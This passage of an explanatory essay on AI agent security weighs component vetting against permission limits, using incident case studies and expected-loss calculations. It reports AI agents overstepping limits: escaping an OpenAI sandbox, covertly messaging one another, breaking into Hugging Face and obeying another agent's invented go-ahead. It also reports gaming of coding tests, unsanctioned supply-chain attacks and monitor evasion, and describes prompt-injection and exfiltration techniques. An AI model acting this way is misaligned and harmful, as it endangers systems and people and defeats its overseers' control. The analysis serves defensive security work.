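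| ContextCrush | No victim named | **Uncertain**, because someone would have to vet the documentation's text | **Probably**, by limiting where the agent could write |

The answer depends on which control a company would have used. For the Amazon Q extension, a signature and a provenance record would both have looked valid, because AWS released the compromised version from its own repository. Detecting the compromise required someone to notice that the packaging script now downloaded an extra file. That change was visible in the repository, and developers removed it soon after the release, so a careful review beforehand could plausibly have caught it.

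Limiting Q's permissions would have needed similar care. The attacker's command turned off the agent's requests for confirmation, so the limits had to be set outside the agent, such as in the operating system or the cloud account. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* also says that the injected code ran as soon as the extension started, and that only its call to the agent failed. The attacker could have written ordinary code to delete files instead of calling the agent, and a sandbox around the agent alone wouldn't have stopped it.

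In the postmark-mcp case, the mail server's own code sent the hidden copy, so a monitor that checked the agent's requests would have shown a normal email to a normal recipient. A mail service that compared each message's addresses with its intended recipient could have blocked the extra address, but the company would have had to set up that check separately.

DockerDash shows a different problem with verification. A developer may ask an assistant to inspect an image because they haven't decided whether to trust it. Letting the assistant inspect only verified images would prevent the attack, but it would also prevent this use. An assistant that could read the metadata without running commands would still be useful.

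Counting the table's "yes" and "probably" answers together, narrower permissions would have helped in six of the eight cases and verified components in four. The cases are well-documented incidents chosen to show different kinds of failure, so they aren't a representative sample. Among the four that harmed users or exposed them to working malware (postmark-mcp, ClawHub, skills.sh and Replit), verification would have helped in three and narrower permissions in two.

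Hindsight also makes both approaches look better than they might have been. After an incident, it is easy to write a permission rule that blocks the attacker's exact action, or to tell a reviewer which file to read. Beforehand, the company would have had to choose a rule that still let the agent work, and the reviewer would have had to find the harmful file among thousands of harmless ones.

### What the AI Risk Quadrant measured

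Scoring many agents by the same method could avoid some of the problems with choosing individual incidents. The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) does this for 100 agents from the second quarter of 2026, in ten classes that include coding assistants, browser agents and agents that run business processes. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) attributes the project to independent researchers, but Adversa AI, which sells security for AI agents, leads it, with contributors from other organisations.

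Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* explains the method. An automated system uses AI models to collect public evidence about each agent, such as documentation and reported vulnerabilities, and then scores it. People review the results that the system flags and approve the final set. The scores cover three things:

- **Attack surface:** how easily someone could compromise the agent, from 1 to 10.
- **Blast radius:** how much damage a compromised agent could do, from 1 to 10.
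- **Defence controls:** how well its protections reduce the risk, from 0 to 15.

The assessment uses default settings, so an optional sandbox doesn't raise an agent's score. Defences also need public evidence to earn full marks, so an agent with a strong but undocumented defence can score poorly. The headline result, that only 11% of the agents combined a large attack surface with strong defences, therefore partly reflects what vendors had published.

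According to Adversa AI, 98% of the agents had all three properties of the lethal trifecta. The definitions are broad. An agent qualifies if it reads anything its operator didn't write, can read any private data, and has any default way to send information outside.

The choice of agents also raises the 98% figure. The researchers included only agents with at least two of four abilities, such as using tools and acting autonomously, and excluded purely chat-based systems. The figure is good evidence that the trifecta is common among the kinds of agents companies buy. It doesn't support Adversa AI's further claim that one hostile document is enough to compromise such an agent, because an attack also has to get past the model and any defences.

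### Does tool execution explain the damage?

Adversa AI also reports that tool execution alone explains 76% of the variance in blast radius. Variance measures how widely the agents' scores are spread. A figure of 100% would mean that an agent's tool execution score predicted its blast radius score exactly.

This doesn't show that limiting tools is the most effective way to reduce damage, because the attack surface and blast radius scores overlap. AIRQ's attack surface score includes a tool execution factor that covers running code, access to files and exposure of credentials, all of which the blast radius score also covers.

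| Blast radius factor | Weight | Also covered by tool execution? |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | 20% | Yes |
| Access to files | 15% | Yes |
| Access to credentials | 15% | Yes |
| Access to networks | 20% | No |
| Acting without approval | 15% | No |
| Deploying software or changing infrastructure | 15% | No |

The overlapping factors make up half the weight. Each factor gets a score from 0 to 4, and the blast radius B is the weighted average, rescaled to a maximum of 10:

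B = 10 × (sum of weight × factor score) / 4

Adversa AI says this doesn't count the same thing twice, because the attack surface score measures how easily an attacker can reach an ability and the blast radius score measures how much damage the ability allows. The distinction is reasonable when scoring one agent, but across many agents the two scores will still tend to rise together, since an agent that can't run code will score low on both.

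A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the six factors vary independently and by the same amount, and that a tool execution score captures the three overlapping factors exactly. The share of the variance it explains comes from the squares of the weights:

(0.20² + 0.15² + 0.15²) / (2 × 0.20² + 4 × 0.15²) = 0.085 / 0.17 = 50%

The scoring formula would therefore give 50% even if an agent's ability to run code were unrelated to its network access or its freedom to act. In practice, agents with one powerful ability often have others. A correlation of only about 0.27 between every pair of factors would raise the figure to 76%.

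The real scores won't match these assumptions exactly, and Adversa AI may have used a simpler measure, such as whether an agent executes tools at all, which would also overlap with the blast radius score. The 76% is therefore weak evidence about the causes of harm, because it mostly reflects a scale that gives higher scores to agents with more powerful tools.

AIRQ's overall score has a similar limitation. With A for attack surface, B for blast radius and D for defence controls, the formula is:

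AIRQ score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

The separate scores are more informative than the total, which can rise when an agent becomes more dangerous. A higher total is supposed to mean that a company can adopt the agent with more confidence. But if an agent has no defences (D = 0) and an attack surface of 5, its total is half its blast radius, so increasing the blast radius from 4 to 10 raises the total from 2 to 5. Adversa AI's guide to the scores labels 2 as critical risk and 5 as the start of low risk.

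The AIRQ report addresses recorded harm most directly in a part that doesn't use its scores. There, Adversa AI says confirmed incidents cluster in connectors, marketplaces, packages and the platforms beneath agents, while most attacks that turn prompt injection into harmful actions are laboratory demonstrations. It concludes that companies should spend first on vetting and signing connectors and keeping bills of materials. Yet the report's summary advises companies to tighten identity controls and monitor outgoing traffic first, saying these measures break most attack chains.

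Vetting components addresses the attacks that have caused most of the confirmed harm so far, while tighter control of agents' identities and outgoing traffic addresses a wider range of attacks that could happen. A company choosing between them has to judge how closely its future losses will resemble the recorded incidents.

### Comparing expected losses

A company can make that judgement explicit by estimating its expected loss, which is the chance of an incident multiplied by the damage it would cause. Suppose the company with the support agent estimates these risks for the coming year:

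- a 4% chance of an attack through a component
- a 10% chance of an attack through content, such as a hostile email
- a 6% chance of a serious error by the agent

For simplicity, assume that only one of these can happen in a year, and that any of them would cost $1 million. All the figures are hypothetical. The expected loss is:

(0.04 + 0.10 + 0.06) × $1,000,000 = $200,000

If vetting stops three-quarters of component attacks, the 4% risk falls to 1%. The other risks stay the same, so the expected loss falls to $170,000:

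(0.01 + 0.10 + 0.06) × $1,000,000 = $170,000

If the company instead limits the agent so that no incident can cost more than $200,000, the expected loss falls to $40,000:

(0.04 + 0.10 + 0.06) × $200,000 = $40,000

Limits do much better here because they reduce the damage from all three risks, while vetting reduces only the smallest one.

Now suppose another company uses an agent to deploy software. It installs many packages but rarely reads anything written by strangers, so its risk is 15% from components and 5% from everything else. The agent has to change live systems to do its job, which leaves little room to restrict it. The best available limits only reduce the damage from $1 million to $900,000. Vetting still stops three-quarters of component attacks:

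- **With vetting:** (0.0375 + 0.05) × $1,000,000 = $87,500
- **With limits:** (0.15 + 0.05) × $900,000 = $180,000

Vetting is now the better choice by a wide margin. Using both controls gives the lowest expected loss for either agent.

| Control | Support agent | Deployment agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Vetting | $170,000 | $87,500 |
| Limits | $40,000 | $180,000 |
| Both | $34,000 | $78,750 |

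The second control saves less than it would have alone. For the support agent, vetting saves $30,000 without the limits but only $6,000 with them. Whether vetting is still worth buying depends on its price, which the example doesn't include.

Which control prevents more loss depends on three quantities. Let s be the share of the total risk that comes from components, v the share of component attacks that vetting stops, and d the share of the damage that limits prevent. Vetting cuts the expected loss by s × v, and limits cut it by d. For the support agent, vetting cuts the loss by 0.20 × 0.75 = 15% and limits cut it by 80%. For the deployment agent, vetting cuts it by 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% and limits cut it by 10%.

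A company often knows d better than s, because it can check which records a credential reaches but has little data on the chance of an attack. A rough estimate of s is sometimes enough to choose between vetting and limits. Vetting that stops three-quarters of component attacks would cut the support agent's expected loss by at most 75%, even if every attack comes through a component, so limits that cut all damage by 80% would do better. For the deployment agent, vetting does better if components account for more than about 13% of the risk.

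The support agent's result is less certain if a hostile component, such as its database server, can avoid the limits. If the limits had no effect on any component attack, the support agent's expected loss with limits would be:

0.04 × $1,000,000 + 0.16 × $200,000 = $72,000

That is still well below the $170,000 with vetting alone. But vetting would save more than limits if components accounted for more than about 52% of the company's risk, so the company could no longer ignore where its risk came from.

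## Do more capable models weaken either approach?

"More capable" here refers to model competence, not agent capability. The two tend to grow together, because people give more access to models that make fewer mistakes. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that it now grants that access routinely. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but one failure could now do more damage.

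A more capable model can raise or lower the overall expected loss. Suppose a new model halves the support agent's chance of a serious failure, and the company then gives the agent access to three times as much data. If the damage from a failure grows in proportion, the expected loss rises by half, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

Competence also changes how agents fail. According to Anthropic, less competent models are more likely to misread a situation and make obvious errors, while more competent models make fewer errors but are better at reaching a goal in ways nobody thought to forbid. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

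### Can a competent agent escape its limits?

The capability approach relies on limits that hold even when the model misbehaves. The objection is that a sufficiently competent agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. Every real barrier is software, and most software has flaws that nobody has discovered. The agent needs only one route that the defenders have failed to close, and running it for hours to search for one costs little.

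A rough calculation shows how competence affects this. Suppose an agent can reach n services from inside its sandbox, and has a chance p of finding a flaw in each one that would let it out. If the chances are independent, the chance of escape is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 services and p = 2%, this is about 33%. If a more capable model raises p to 10%, it rises to about 88%. Cutting the services to three would then lower it to about 27%. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a designer would want a confined agent to reach as few services as possible.

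Some of the relevant skills are improving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in, then asked models to take control of the network's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

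AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI system was responding to the attacks. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The test also measured breaking into a network, which is a different task from breaking out of a sandbox, although the skills overlap.

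A sandbox can also reveal more than its owner expects. In April 2026, AISI reported that an OpenClaw agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents got out of an environment for testing their hacking skills in July 2026. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet through a shared service that supplied software packages. They then broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, with no outside attacker directing them.

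The incident began with agents trying to cheat on their assigned tasks by finding the solutions elsewhere. They also rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, but these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken or impossible task and stop, which would give an agent less reason to test its limits.

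OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure what they could do, and the monitors it used elsewhere weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would behave this way, but better evidence of how well the sandbox worked. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, and the agents still got past it by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service.

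OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The company says its current monitoring, which reads the model's written reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before that breach. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, and a known pattern is easier to detect than an unfamiliar one. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also says models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to try.

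### Was the confinement incomplete?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident exposed a flawed implementation and does not show that confinement can't work. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections, but the package service could make outside requests for them, so mediation was incomplete. The service's shared storage also let separate runs exchange information, and the service gave agents far more network access than they needed to fetch packages. On this view, OpenAI should have applied the principles of confinement to shared services and indirect routes as well.

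Some failures that look like escapes require no skill at escaping. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do once there. Its example is a gym agent whose permissions limited which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. A stronger sandbox would not fix this, because the permission was too broad.

The diagnosis of incomplete mediation fits the OpenAI incident well, but investigators can describe almost any escape as a gap in mediation once they know how the agent got out. The diagnosis doesn't show that developers can find the gaps beforehand and still have a useful agent. OpenAI tested its sandbox and missed one. The paper acknowledges that complete implementations are difficult to build and validate, particularly when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. Useful systems that kept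 resisting competent agents with plenty of time to attack them would be better evidence.

The cryptographer Matthew Green warns that agents could spread hostile instructions to one another even if every sandbox works. In an essay quoted by Willison, he notes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. Email, Slack and shared documents could carry instructions between personal agents belonging to different people in the same way. Green argues that this would make a worm possible, with hostile instructions making each agent pass them to the next. The support agent has to read mail from strangers, so the company can only restrict what it does afterwards.

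### When the model chooses the components

Component trust has a different problem as models improve. When a coding agent finds and installs its own packages and skills, it makes a decision that a reviewer used to make.

In 2026, Aikido recorded one to four daily downloads for react-codeshift, an invented package name. These downloads suggest that agents do choose badly in practice, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how often agents read the same instructions and didn't install the package.

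Counts for hostile components have a similar gap. For example, the count of 1.7 million installs for the copied Paperclip skills doesn't distinguish installs chosen by agents from those chosen by their users.

A more competent model might invent fewer package names, and any agent can check that a package exists before installing it. That check no longer helps once an attacker registers the invented name. The agent then has to judge whether the publisher is trustworthy, often from a description the publisher wrote.

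The OpenAI incident suggests that models can be poor judges of whom to trust. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not discerning enough about whom they worked with, although some agents refused to take part. A hostile package could similarly contain a false assurance that the user had approved its installation.

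Competent agents can also attack the supply chain. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in AISI's simulations, with cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that in its own tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results can be true, because Astra could violate fewer restrictions overall while attacking supply chains more often.

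A company can let the agent propose a package but leave the final decision to ordinary software, which would install the package only if it was on an approved list or had been public for at least a day. A one-day wait would probably have kept out the malicious PyPI packages from the skills.sh attacker and from Claude Mythos 5, because defenders caught them within hours. It would not have stopped the copied skills, which stayed up for weeks.

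This rule controls which components the agent uses by limiting what the agent can do, so it belongs to both approaches. But it may require a package service between the agent and the internet, and OpenAI's agents got out through such a service.

### Resistance to prompt injection

Newer models resist many known injections, which helps both approaches. If the support agent's model ignores the hidden request for customer records, the monitor has less to block and staff may have fewer actions to approve. The model may also ignore a poisoned tool description that a reviewer missed. This resistance doesn't help against a package like postmark-mcp, whose code copied emails without needing to influence the model.

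Anthropic has published results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and around 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts in which the attacker adapted to earlier results. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may do better.

Persistence alone could account for the increase. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

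1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The reported figure is somewhat lower, perhaps because 0.1% is rounded or because every attempt fails against some targets. For a support mailbox, the result after 100 attempts is more relevant than the result after one, since a stranger can easily send 100 emails.

A fixed test contains only attacks that someone has already written. Developers can train a model against similar attacks, so its score may rise without any improvement against new ones. An adaptive attacker looks for whatever the training missed. Even an adaptive test measures resistance only to the attackers who took part, and a future attacker may have more time or the help of a more capable model.

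In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies, then looked more closely at 22 that had tested attacks and released supporting material. They found limited testing of defences against adaptive attackers. Most of the evidence concerned single agents, with less on long-running attacks or complex groups of agents. Baek and colleagues caution that these findings describe the studies they selected, not the whole field.

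Some hostile instructions also don't look like injections. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One of its steps sent cloud credentials to an outside address. According to Anthropic, Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so their source wasn't unusual. Anthropic says that only limits on the agent's access to files and network connections would have stopped the theft.

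Skills create a similar difficulty. A model can learn to ignore commands hidden in an email, but an agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill its user installed. Better resistance to injection may therefore protect the support agent more from hostile customers than from hostile skill authors.

### The software that enforces the limits

Limits on an agent also depend on components. A company that uses a sandbox has to trust the people who wrote and maintain it, and an undetected flaw matters more when the agent is capable enough to find it. AISI expects that sandboxing could become less reliable as models get better at escaping, according to Help Net Security. In the OpenAI incident, the barrier depended on the package service, a third-party product that OpenAI hosted itself, so the service was part of the trusted computing base.

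Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the user's own, and could contact only approved domains. One of these was Anthropic's service, which Cowork needed to work. An outside party showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's files to the attacker's account on that service. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the domain check allowed the upload because it covered only the destination. Anthropic fixed this by also checking whose credential each request carried.

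Anthropic says that established isolation software has held up across its products, while parts it built itself have failed. This supports applying component trust to the enforcement software, because there is better evidence for a sandbox that has survived years of attacks than for a new one. However, OpenAI hadn't written the package service that failed. A good record of distributing packages doesn't show that a service can confine an agent, which needs its own evidence.

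Isolation can also make components harder to inspect. The virtual machine that confined Claude in Cowork also blocked the software companies use to monitor their computers for attacks. Administrators can retrieve logs later, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because they were hard to audit inside it. Administrators now decide which of these servers to allow, so Cowork relies on vetting them instead of confining them to the virtual machine.

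Vetting in turn depends on limits. To see what an unfamiliar tool does, a reviewer has to run it where it can't cause much harm. Anthropic recommends trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first. Limits are still necessary after a tool passes, because a genuine tool can return hostile text and a remote one can change after approval.

### Approving extensions and permissions together

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that companies should govern extensions and permissions together. An extension, such as a skill or plugin, adds new instructions, code, permissions and an update channel to the trusted computing base, so it changes both whom the user relies on and what the agent can do. If separate teams handle these questions, one might approve a stranger's refund skill and another might let the agent read every customer's record, without either knowing that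 the skill could use that access.

The researchers propose a software layer that checks an extension before it receives any authority. It would verify the publisher's identity, the extension's origin, its declared permissions and its attestation, and check whether anyone has revoked it. One way to do this is with a signed manifest, a file that records such details. The refund skill's manifest might name its publisher, exact version and two permissions: reading the refund policy and calculating an amount. The agent's software would enforce that list, which existing skill standards don't require.

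Under such a system, a company approves one version of a component together with a specific set of permissions. The refund skill might need only a quick review if it receives just the two permissions in its manifest, but a much stricter one if it can also access the customer table. If either the version or the permissions change, the company has to decide again, so a malicious update released after the first approval would need a new one even if it asked for no new permissions.

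Enforcing P is harder for skills than for separate programs. Instructions from several skills mix in the model's input, so a monitor may be unable to identify which skill caused a request. Suppose the refund skill may read the refund policy and a second skill may send mail. If the agent receives both sets of permissions, hostile text in the refund skill can make it send mail. If it receives only the permissions that both skills share, it has none and can do neither job. Running each skill in its own session would keep the permissions separate, but the company would then have to control what passes between sessions.

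Li and colleagues also want agents to keep a record of the inputs, extensions and permissions behind each action. Investigators could use it to tell whether a leak came from a hostile email, a malicious extension or the model's mistake. Their paper is a research agenda, and they have not yet tested whether such governance would stop unsafe extensions without making useful ones impractical.
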